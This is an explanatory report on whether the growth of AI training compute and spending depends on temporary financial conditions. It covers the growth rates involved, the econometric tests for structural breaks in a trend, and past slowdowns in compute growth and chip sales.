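# Do AI compute and investment trends depend on temporary financial conditions?

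## What is being projected, and how could money make it temporary?

The computation used to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown more than threefold a year. Many forecasts of AI progress extend this growth to 2030. The growth depends on engineering, but also on investors who pay for data centers years before the revenue arrives, lenders, suppliers that back their customers' borrowing, and tax rules that favor new equipment. Any of these can change, so extending the past trend means assuming, even if only implicitly, that financial conditions will keep supporting it.

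### The quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶, some 1,600 times as many. Forecasters track training compute because larger training runs have tended to produce better models. In 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public databases on AI inputs, estimated that increases in scale explained about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models.

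Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center needs $38 billion of capex up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The supply of funds matters because almost all the money has to be in place before the data center starts operating. Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In April 2026, Axios's *AI's compute wars* reported that hyperscaler capex on AI would reach nearly $700 billion that year. Capex doesn't translate directly into compute, because some of the $700 billion goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to keeping existing systems running.

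Training cost is a narrower figure. Epoch AI amortizes the price of a computing cluster, spreading it over time and charging a training run only for the time it uses the machines. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, although the hardware behind a frontier model (one of the largest of its time) costs billions.

A financial regime is a lasting set of funding conditions: the price of capital, who supplies it, on what terms, and how the state taxes or subsidizes it. A lasting rise in interest rates, the repeal of a large tax break, or a shift from spending out of profits to borrowing would change the regime, but a bad week on the stock market would not.

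### The straight line

A straight-line projection assumes that a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor every year. If the largest training run today uses C₀ operations and the yearly factor is g, the largest run t years from now uses

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ.

Taking logarithms gives log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g, which is the equation of a straight line. The name comes from the fact that growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale.

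In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tested the method on past models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and multiplying by 4 every year, it projected a largest model of about 1×10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4×10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Multiplying by 5 gave 3×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates for the actual models are 2×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵, so both fall between the two projections. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the factors of 4 and 5 came from a record that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. When Epoch AI used only models released before GPT-3, the plausible factor ranged from about 3 to about 7. The actual models still fell within the projected range, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had a wide one, since over three and a half years the higher rate yields a model roughly 20 times larger than the lower rate.

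The current rates come mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, and from Epoch's supporting pages.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 | 4× to 6× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | no start date given | none given |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | early 2023 to end of 2025 | 1.36× to 1.66× |

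Price-performance is the computing power bought per dollar spent on chips. Epoch AI calculates it for each quarter by dividing the total rated speed of all the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars.

### How much of the growth is money?

The three rates belong together. The compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on it times the computation each dollar buys, so their growth factors multiply:

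compute growth = spending growth × price-performance growth.

With the figures in the table, 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the observed 5. Because the factors multiply, the way to divide the credit between them is to compare logarithms, which add. Spending supplies ln 3.5 / ln 5, or about 78% of the growth. Better chips supply about 25%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 5.2 is slightly more than 5.)

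That split is approximate because the three rates cover different periods and measure slightly different things. The price-performance figure includes only chips, which make up only about half of training cost; the rest goes to other hardware and energy. It also uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach, and averages over all AI chips sold, most of which are never used in a frontier training run.

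A cleaner check compares the compute and cost of two models. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the cost in Epoch AI's table rose from about $2 million to about $500 million, or 250-fold, while compute rose about 1,600-fold, so computation per dollar must have risen about 6.5-fold. Per year, that is roughly 4.2× for compute, 2.9× for cost and 1.44× for computation per dollar, and spending accounts for about 75% of the growth in compute. The published costs are rounded to one digit, so the true share could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Two models are a small sample, but the cost and compute figures at least cover the same models over the same years.

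Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give an older, lower estimate of cost growth in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They found that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. If compute grew fivefold a year, 2.4× cost growth would reduce spending's share of that growth to about 54%. But these two rates don't fit together well, because 2.4 × 1.49 is only 3.6, which is below the interval for compute growth since 2020. Costs probably grew more slowly in the earlier years that Cottier and colleagues included. Spending is the larger factor with either cost estimate, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for the whole period since 2010, over which it estimates that compute grew 4.4× a year.

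Amortized spending rises both when a developer buys more chips and when it trains on the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of a run 1.53×, and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Longer runs account for about a third of the resulting growth in compute on a log scale, and they require no new cluster, though a cluster cannot earn money from customers while it is training.

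Run length cannot keep growing for many years, because new methods and chips would make the model obsolete before it was finished. Frontier runs seem to have already settled at around two months, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned. If so, the price of the largest cluster would have to rise about 3.4× a year to sustain the fivefold trend, compared with about 2.2× if runs were still lengthening at the old rate. Spending may therefore account for a larger share of compute growth in the future than it has in the past.

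Price-performance also depends partly on finance. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within about a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so it might cut prices if buyers ran short of money, and each remaining dollar would then buy more compute. But a long slump could slow gains in price-performance by shrinking the sales that pay for the next generation.

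### Forecasts that depend on the line

Several well-known forecasts take these growth rates as inputs. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, or some 10²⁹ FLOP, on clusters that cost around $200 billion each. It projects this growth in compute "as long as investment keeps growing", and treats continued investment as the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI is optimistic because AI developers' revenue has been growing two- to threefold a year, which would make such clusters affordable, and because companies' spending plans already fit the trend until 2028. An earlier Epoch AI report on whether scaling could last until 2030 examined physical bottlenecks in detail but left a thorough analysis of investment decisions out of its scope.

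Other forecasts estimate how many models will exceed a compute threshold. Regulators want to know this because the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of the largest training run in each year from hardware investment, hardware price-performance and training time. It then assumes that smaller models will be distributed below that maximum in the same proportions as since 2010.

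Epoch AI's median scenario has a $200 billion cluster and 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. In its conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction, investment in the largest cluster then levels off at $30 billion, and there are only 61 such models. The scenarios also differ in how many models developers release, so investment does not explain the whole gap. Epoch AI gives disappointing AI progress as an example of what could cause the plateau. More expensive capital could also cause it, even if models kept improving, so the likelihood of the conservative scenario does not depend only on the technology's prospects.

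*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts instead from the total stock of computing power available for AI and divides the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It projects 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶. Slower data center construction would reduce the stock and lower all of these counts.

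Most of the numbers so far, both past trends and projections, come from Epoch AI. It publishes its data and methods, and no one else has comparable coverage. But agreement between its forecasts and its trend estimates is not independent confirmation of either.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Public argument about an "AI bubble" tends to conflate three claims: that AI shares are overpriced, that AI investment will fall, and that growth in AI compute will slow. Each can be true without the others.

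Shares are overpriced if their prices exceed what the companies' future profits can justify. This could be true even if every planned data center opens on time. For instance, customers might get most of the benefit of AI because of competition, leaving little for shareholders. A company that pays for its chips out of current earnings can also keep buying them after its share price drops.

Investment in chips and buildings can fall even if the stock market isn't overpriced, because higher interest rates or the end of a tax break can make a sensible project unprofitable. A fall in investment does not immediately show up in the size of training runs. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier training run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips while it was under way. A developer that wanted a bigger run could use more of the existing chips, if it could pay for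 them.

That slack would run out in less than five years at the rates seen so far. Installed capacity was growing about 2.3× a year and frontier runs about 5×, so a single run would eventually fill the entire stock. Epoch AI similarly argues that the top AI developers can for now expand faster than the world's supply of compute, but that their growth becomes tied to total production as their share of it grows. Keeping up the pace would then require the whole build-out to accelerate, and AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

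The compute trend bends when the yearly growth factor of training compute drops below its past value and stays there. This can happen without a fall in investment. If spending on the largest runs only doubled every year while chips improved 1.49× a year, compute would grow about 3× a year instead of 5×. After four years, the largest run would be about an eighth of the size it would have reached at 5× a year. The trend could also bend for reasons that have little to do with finance, such as a shortage of electricity or a decision by developers to use more of their chips for serving customers.

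Evidence for one of these claims therefore needs further argument before it supports another. A statistical test that finds a bubble in Nvidia's share price is not direct evidence about FLOP. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth, based on the case of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That could be right even if AI shares are overpriced.

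### The test for dependence

This report treats growth as dependent on a funding condition if it would have been slower without that condition. Cheap capital and fast growth occurring together doesn't establish this, because good news about AI produces both. A model that impresses customers raises demand for chips and also makes investors more willing to lend. If customers' spending alone would have covered the cost of the chips, the investors' willingness to lend had little effect on growth.

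The size of a subsidy or loan is a poor guide to how much compute growth depends on it, because that depends on how far companies change their plans when the terms change. For example, a tax break might let companies deduct the cost of a data center in the year they build it. One company would have built the same data center anyway, so repealing the tax break would not change its compute. Another would have built half as much or waited two years without the tax break, so some of its growth does depend on it. The total tax saving is the same in both cases.

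Dependence on a financial condition makes growth temporary only if that condition can end within the forecast period. Growth that relies on a permanent feature of the tax code is therefore more likely to last than growth that relies on one supplier's willingness to guarantee its customers' debts, even if both add the same number of dollars this year.

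## How can a statistical test show that a growth trend has broken?

If AI growth depends on a funding condition, it should slow after that condition ends. But compute and spending figures scatter around any trend, so one weak quarter, or a year without a record-setting model, may not signal a slowdown. A structural break is a lasting change in the growth rate or level of a series. Since 1960, econometricians have developed tests to distinguish these breaks from ordinary scatter.

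### A trend line that can bend

The tests start from a regression of log compute, or log spending, on time. Let yᵢ be the natural logarithm of the compute that went into model i, and tᵢ its release date in years. A straight-line projection assumes

yᵢ = a + b tᵢ + uᵢ,

where a sets the level, b is the slope and uᵢ is the model's distance from the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. The yearly growth factor is exp(b), so a slope of 1.61 means fivefold growth.

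In a kinked trend, the slope changes at some date τ but the line stays connected:

yᵢ = a + b tᵢ + d × max(0, tᵢ − τ) + uᵢ.

If growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, the change in slope is d = ln 2.5 − ln 5 = −0.69. A discontinuous trend also lets the level jump at the break date τ, so it is equivalent to fitting a separate line on each side of τ.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. To apply the Chow test to a trend, an analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the suspected date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

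F = [(R₁ − R₂) / k] ÷ [R₂ / (n − p)].

Here R₁ is the sum of squared residuals (the distances from the fitted line) with one line, and R₂ is the sum with two. There are n observations, k coefficients that may change (the level and the slope, so k = 2), and p coefficients in the two-line model (p = 4).

Suppose that 40 observations give R₁ = 20 and R₂ = 16. Then F = (4/2) ÷ (16/36) = 4.5. Without a break, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the single line.

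That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data, for instance because a tax law took effect then. Someone who picks the date where the chart seems to bend has in effect searched for the largest F, and will too often find a break where none exists.

### Searching for the date

When the date of a possible break is unknown, the sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum) takes the largest test statistic across all plausible dates. Quandt proposed this approach in 1960, as Casini and Perron (2018) describe in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. It needs a higher threshold than a test at one known date, because every extra candidate date gives random scatter another chance to look like a break. Ordinary theory could not provide that threshold, since a break date has no meaning if there was no break. Andrews (1993) worked out thresholds for a wide class of models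 in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*.

Andrews (2003) published a corrected table of thresholds. When two coefficients can change, the 5% threshold for the Wald statistic is 5.97 for a single fixed date and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the sample. The Wald statistic is roughly F times the number of coefficients that can change, so the equivalent F thresholds are about 3.0 and 5.9. The F of 4.5 in the example above is therefore evidence of a break if the date was chosen in advance, but not if it was found by searching.

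Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables do not trend, but time does. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) also excludes trending variables from its theory of testing. For a regular series such as quarterly capex, an analyst can instead test for a change in the average growth rate. Only one coefficient can then change, and the 5% threshold is 8.68 if the analyst searches for the break date and about 3.8 if the date is fixed in advance. This works poorly for individual models, because the scatter among them is much larger than the underlying change from one model to the next.

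The thresholds are also approximations for large samples. Hansen's lecture notes *Structural Breaks* (2012) test a forecasting regression for US GDP on about 200 quarters of data. The statistic was 27, which gives a p-value of 0.008 by the standard approximation. Hansen then simulated many series with no break, ran the full search on each, and counted how often the largest statistic reached 27. This raised the p-value to 0.106, which is only weak evidence of a break.

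A break can remain statistically significant when the test is repeated on simulated data. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) found a break in US manufacturing productivity with a p-value of 0.0016. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) repeated that test on simulated data and got 0.0097, which is weaker but still strong evidence. The productivity series had about 650 monthly observations, many more than any AI series.

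### More than one break

Growth might slow for two years and then resume its old pace. A test that allows only one break can miss the slowdown because growth looks similar before and after it. The method of Bai and Perron allows several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it considers every way of cutting the series into segments, fits a regression to each segment, and keeps the cuts that leave the smallest total of squared residuals. A series of 40 observations has at most 820 possible segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then find the best combination.

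Bai and Perron provide three tests. The first compares no breaks with a fixed number of breaks, the second compares no breaks with any number up to a limit such as five, and the third compares a given number with one more. In the third test, the threshold rises with each additional break. When two coefficients can change, the 5% threshold is 12.89 for the first break, 14.50 for the second and 15.42 for the third. Adding breaks one at a time can stop too early, so Casini and Perron recommend first testing whether there are any breaks.

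This method is less reliable on short series. Three breaks in 40 observations leave four lines with an average of ten points each, so a few unusual models could determine the fit of any one line.

### Watching for a break as data arrive

An analyst who reruns a break test every quarter will eventually get a false alarm. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test of Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) allows for repeated checking. At each new observation, the analyst fits the line to the earlier data only, forecasts the new point, and divides the forecast error by its standard error. The analyst then adds up these standardized one-step-ahead prediction errors, as Dufour (1982) describes them. If the trend is stable, errors in both directions tend to cancel, but after a slowdown most forecasts are too high and the sum drifts downward.

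For a run of N forecasts, the software company Estima gives the 5% boundary after j of them as

±0.948 √N × (1 + 2j/N).

With 20 forecasts, the boundary widens from about 4.7 after the first to 12.7 after the last. The formula requires the number of forecasts to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover monitoring that continues indefinitely.

CUSUM is better at detecting early breaks in a data series than late ones, so it may miss a recent funding reversal. According to Stata's documentation, simulations by Ploberger and Krämer showed that a version using residuals from a single fit to the whole sample is better at detecting late breaks. Casini and Perron warn that tests that do not model the break explicitly, including CUSUM, can become less sensitive as the break gets larger, because a large break inflates the estimate of ordinary noise against which the test measures it.

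The sup-F test has a similar limitation, since it usually excludes the first and last 15% of the sample as possible break dates. In a 16-year record with evenly spaced data, it therefore can't identify a break in the most recent 2.4 years. Searching closer to the end produces more false alarms. When van Norden narrowed the excluded portion to 5%, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected a stable trend 8.6% of the time.

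Andrews designed a separate test for a break near the end of a sample. Hansen explains that it compares the residuals in the last few observations with those in every earlier window of the same length. If only 2% of the earlier windows fitted at least as badly as the latest one, the p-value is 0.02. The test assumes that the noise has not changed, so an increase in noise can look like a change in trend.

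### Comparing straight and broken lines

Instead of testing one hypothesis, an analyst can fit several shapes and ask which describes the data best after a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI did this in its 2024 study of training compute, fitting simple, kinked and discontinuous exponentials and a hyperbolic curve. Its main measure was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a regression,

BIC = n ln(R/n) + q ln n,

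where R is the sum of squared residuals and q the number of fitted quantities. Lower is better. A straight line has two fitted quantities. A kink adds the change in slope and the break date, and a discontinuity adds a jump as well.

With 40 observations, each extra quantity adds ln 40, or about 3.7 points, to BIC. To have a lower BIC than the straight line, a kink must reduce the squared residuals by about 17%, and a discontinuity by about 24%. The two-line fit in the earlier example reduced them by 20%, so BIC favors the straight line, in agreement with the sup-F test. If a kink had produced the same 20% reduction, BIC would have favored it weakly, by about 1.6 points.

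Epoch AI chose the break date with the lowest BIC among dates that left at least ten models on each side. It also checked how well each shape predicted models left out of the fit. To see how much the answer depended on particular models, it drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the original list, with some models repeated and others missing, and refitted every shape to each sample.

This bootstrap resamples the models to test how stable the preferred shape is, whereas Hansen's simulates series without a break to measure how often the search would find one anyway. A kinked line could be preferred in nearly all the resamples even if the kink came from random drift, because every resample comes from the same history.

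### How long detection takes

After a real break, the evidence accumulates only as fast as new data. Suppose that m observations arrive each year, with independent errors of standard deviation σ in log units. T years after the break, mT points lie along the new line. Their dates are spread evenly over T years and so have a variance of T²/12. The standard error of the new slope is therefore about

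σ ÷ √(mT × T²/12) = σ √(12 / (mT³)).

The error shrinks quickly because extra time both adds points and lengthens the line. If the earlier record is long enough to treat the old slope as known, the change in slope, d, reaches two standard errors when

T = (48σ² / (m d²))^(1/3).

The following table applies the formula to two cases. The noise levels are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. With a σ of 0.08, a typical quarter is about 8% above or below the trend, and with a σ of 0.7, a typical model is above or below it by a factor of two.

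| | Quarterly capex | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per year (m) | 4 | 5 |
| Noise (σ) | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Growth before and after | 70%, then 25% a year | 5×, then 2.5× a year |
| Change in slope (d) | −0.31 | −0.69 |
| Years to a two-standard-error signal | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Years for an 80% chance of that signal | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Years for an 80% chance, date unknown | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The last two rows are included because a change of exactly two standard errors has only about an even chance of crossing the threshold. The bottom row also uses 2.9 standard errors instead of two, as a rough allowance for searching over dates; 2.9 is the square root of Andrews's 8.68.

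Spending data should therefore give an earlier warning than data on models, even ignoring the time companies need to install the chips and train on them. Frontier compute could grow at half its old growth factor for two or three years before the slowdown was detectable in data on the models.

An analyst can detect a break sooner by assuming that the growth rate changed without a jump in the level. Making the new trend line start where the old one ends halves the standard error, so a two-standard-error signal takes about 0.6 years for capex and 1.3 years for frontier models. If the level did jump, the jump will show up in the fit as a change in growth.

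Correlated errors lengthen both detection delays. If each frontier model's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous model's, the 2.1-year delay would become almost three years. If shocks to quarterly capex never faded, detecting a break would take five quarters instead of four. With permanent shocks, the standard error falls only with the square root of the observation time T, so halving it takes four times as long, compared with 1.6 times as long when errors are independent.

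van Norden measured such delays by simulation for Canadian productivity growth, a series in which shocks do persist. The end-of-sample test had an even chance of detecting a doubling of the growth rate after about six quarters. For a 50% increase, half as large a change, it needed about five years.

### What the tests cannot settle

Random drift can look like a break. The regression above treats each error as independent, but a company that doubles its budget this year will probably plan next year's budget from the doubled level. The series then drifts away from any fixed line for years at a time, and a test that assumes independent errors can wrongly detect a break. Casini and Perron explain that the standard theory rules out errors that accumulate in this way. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when the explanatory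 variables are very persistent or the size of the noise changes. It recommends simulating the thresholds with a "wild bootstrap", which handles both problems. Tests exist to distinguish drift from a broken trend, but a few dozen observations are seldom enough to decide.

The choice of models also complicates the test. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it was released, so smaller models are missing from the frontier data instead of appearing as low points. Its broader list of "notable" models includes those with more than 1,000 citations, which recent models have had little time to collect. The newest data, where a funding effect would appear, will probably also change the most as the database fills in.

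The compute figures are estimates, and analysts revise them. If developers stopped publishing training details and analysts began inferring them, the change of method alone could create a break in the data. Even official statistics have this problem. Van Norden found strong evidence of a 1999 break in Canadian productivity growth, but that evidence vanished with the May 2002 revision of GDP.

A test can only roughly date a real break. In Hansen's GDP example, the best estimate of the break date was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011, the end of the sample. Even a three-year interval would cover several changes in interest rates, chip generations and training methods, any of which could be the cause. Epoch AI found a slowdown in frontier compute around 2018 but could not determine its cause.

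No break test can measure how much a trend depends on a condition that never changed during the sample. Suppose compute would have grown 2.5× a year without investors' willingness to fund losses, and this willingness raised growth to 5×. In natural logs, the underlying slope is 0.92 and investors add 0.69, for a total of 1.61. If investors were equally willing every year, we can estimate only the total, because log compute would follow the same straight line if investors contributed nothing and the underlying slope were 1.61. But if the willingness ended, growth would fall to 2.5× in the first case and stay at 5× in the second.

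## Has the growth of AI compute and spending already changed pace?

Analysts have extrapolated the growth of AI compute before, and the trend ended almost immediately. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It estimated a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

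### The trend that OpenAI found

Better chips contributed, but most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, but argued that it could last several more years because the hardware behind the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

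In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long spending could keep up with the growth in compute. Even with cheaper hardware, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. If specialized chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could continue for another three or four years, until about 2028 at the latest.

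The rapid growth trend in compute for the largest AI training runs had ended by 2021. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the largest run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. According to Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020 (one is about 8.6×10¹⁹ operations), while the trend implied 20,000. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a run of more than a million petaFLOPS-days, costing over $450 million. Staying on the trend would have cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already done so.

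Carey was right that the pace could not last, as were Lohn and Musser, but it ended before developers reached the limit of what they could afford. The largest runs then cost around $10 million or less, three orders of magnitude below Carey's ceiling for a private company. The slowdown also looked larger than it was because OpenAI's trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually large for its time. The next few models would probably have fallen below the line even if the underlying growth had not changed.

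### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI tested for this break in 2024 by comparing straight and broken lines. The results for models released up to May 2024 are below (a lower BIC is better). The straight-line growth rates cover the whole period, starting in 2010 for frontier models and in June 2017 for language models.

| Models | Shape | BIC | Latest growth per year | Best break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
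| Frontier, without AlphaGo | straight | 222.4 | 5.3× | none |
| | kinked | 201.5 | 4.2× | January 2018 |
| | discontinuous | 203.2 | 4.8× | August 2018 |
| Frontier, with AlphaGo | straight | 239.3 | 5.3× | none |
| | kinked | 201.4 | 3.3× | January 2018 |
| | discontinuous | 195.1 | 4.4× | June 2018 |
| Ten largest language models | straight | 151.2 | 10.0× | none |
| | kinked | 136.3 | 5.0× | June 2020 |
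| | discontinuous | 135.7 | 6.7× | June 2020 |

The evidence for some slowdown at the frontier is strong. Both broken lines beat the straight line by about 20 points or more, and did so in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. A discontinuous line also fit best in every sample when Epoch AI varied the definition of the frontier from the five largest models to the 20 largest.

The size and date of the slowdown are much less certain. Epoch AI's preferred estimate is that growth fell to 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×) sometime between October 2016 and August 2019. This estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including these two outliers makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3× a year. In its 2022 analysis, which defined large models differently and had fewer of them, Epoch AI estimated growth of only 2.3×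 a year from 2016 to 2022.

The break also disappears in Epoch AI's full list of notable models, which has 333 compute estimates. The straight line had the lowest BIC, and each alternative beat it in fewer than half of the bootstrap samples. Compute for these models grew 4.1× a year throughout. The slowdown therefore happened among the largest models, whose compute growth fell to about the rate of the field as a whole.

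Growth in language model compute probably slowed in 2020 because language models had caught up with the largest models of any kind. They started from a low base and grew about tenfold a year as developers began to favor them, reaching that size around the release of GPT-3. Growth since then is estimated at 5.0× a year, but it could be anywhere from 3.1× to 7.3×.

Epoch AI offered a similar explanation for the 2018 slowdown. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed to the pace at which they could get them. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, because the estimated break changed with many modeling choices and the cause could not be determined from the compute record alone.

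In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) also found that a kinked line fit compute growth far better than a straight one, counting only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Lohn instead attributed the slowdown to cost and diminishing returns. On a set of programming problems, Lohn estimated that increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the success rate from 64% to 74%, while a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91%. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had also lengthened, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

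The end of a one-time catch-up fits the slowdown better than diminishing returns do. Diminishing returns should have kept slowing growth as models became more expensive, but growth did not keep slowing, at least until mid-2025. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. That is 4× a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the period after 2018.

The slower trend also fits later models better than OpenAI's does. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× to 5× a year gives a range for March 2023 that includes GPT-4's training compute, while doubling every 3.4 months gives about 15 times GPT-4's compute.

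### The slowdown in chip sales after 2023

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 chip.

These figures are estimates, and most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5× in either direction. If the errors at the start and end of 2023 were independent, growth that year could have been between about 3.4× and 10.6×, which is still above 2.5×. Nvidia's reported revenue also points to a slowdown. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's sales of computing products as $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the one after that, so growth fell from 3.4× to 2.6×.

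Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip spending and price-performance show how much of this came from increased spending. The table adds up the quarters for each year, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Growth from one year to the next | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| Computing power sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |

Spending growth fell by much more than growth in computing power. Buyers spent about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Better chips, mainly Nvidia's Blackwell generation, made up most of the difference in 2025. Without that improvement, computing power sold would have grown only 1.6× that year.

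This series can be tested for a break, but the tests are weak. When applied to the computing power implied by these figures, the test for a change in average growth rate gives its largest statistic, about 13, for a break after the third quarter of 2023. This exceeds 8.68, the threshold for a search across possible break dates. But only two quarterly growth rates come before that date, and the threshold assumes a large sample, whereas this one has 11 growth rates. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed to the company's reported sales as of July 2026.

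### How training can outgrow chip sales

If chip sales grow 2.5× a year and frontier training compute grows 5×, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute must double each year. This is possible for a while because the share is still small.

Developers can put a larger share of the world's chips into one training run by using a larger fraction of their own chips or by increasing their share of the world's total. OpenAI has been doing the latter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4× a year. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5× a year, OpenAI's share of it grows 1.6× a year at that pace. The fraction of OpenAI's chips used for its largest run then has to grow only 1.25× a year for the run's compute to keep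 growing 5× a year.

The share of the world's chips will probably be the first of these to run out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they start at 20% and grow 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×, as it did in 2025, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. If the stock instead grew at the 2.5× rate of recent chip sales, they would reach that share in about three years, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that maintaining 4× growth after that would require AI capex to more than double every year.

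Growth in frontier training compute may also have slowed already. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models released after early 2025, and the largest training run in its overview is Grok 4, from July 2025. At 5× a year, the largest run of November 2026 would be more than eight times as big as Grok 4's. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers could make up the difference by training for longer or across several sites. But the slower data center growth is also consistent with a slowdown in training compute, which could take two or three years to show up in data on the models.

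### Capital expenditure has not slowed

Hyperscaler spending gives a faster signal. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that the five companies' capex had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, to nearly $500 billion in 2025. Extending that trend gives $770 billion for 2026. Companies define capex differently, so Epoch AI used their regulatory filings to add up cash spending and new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases.

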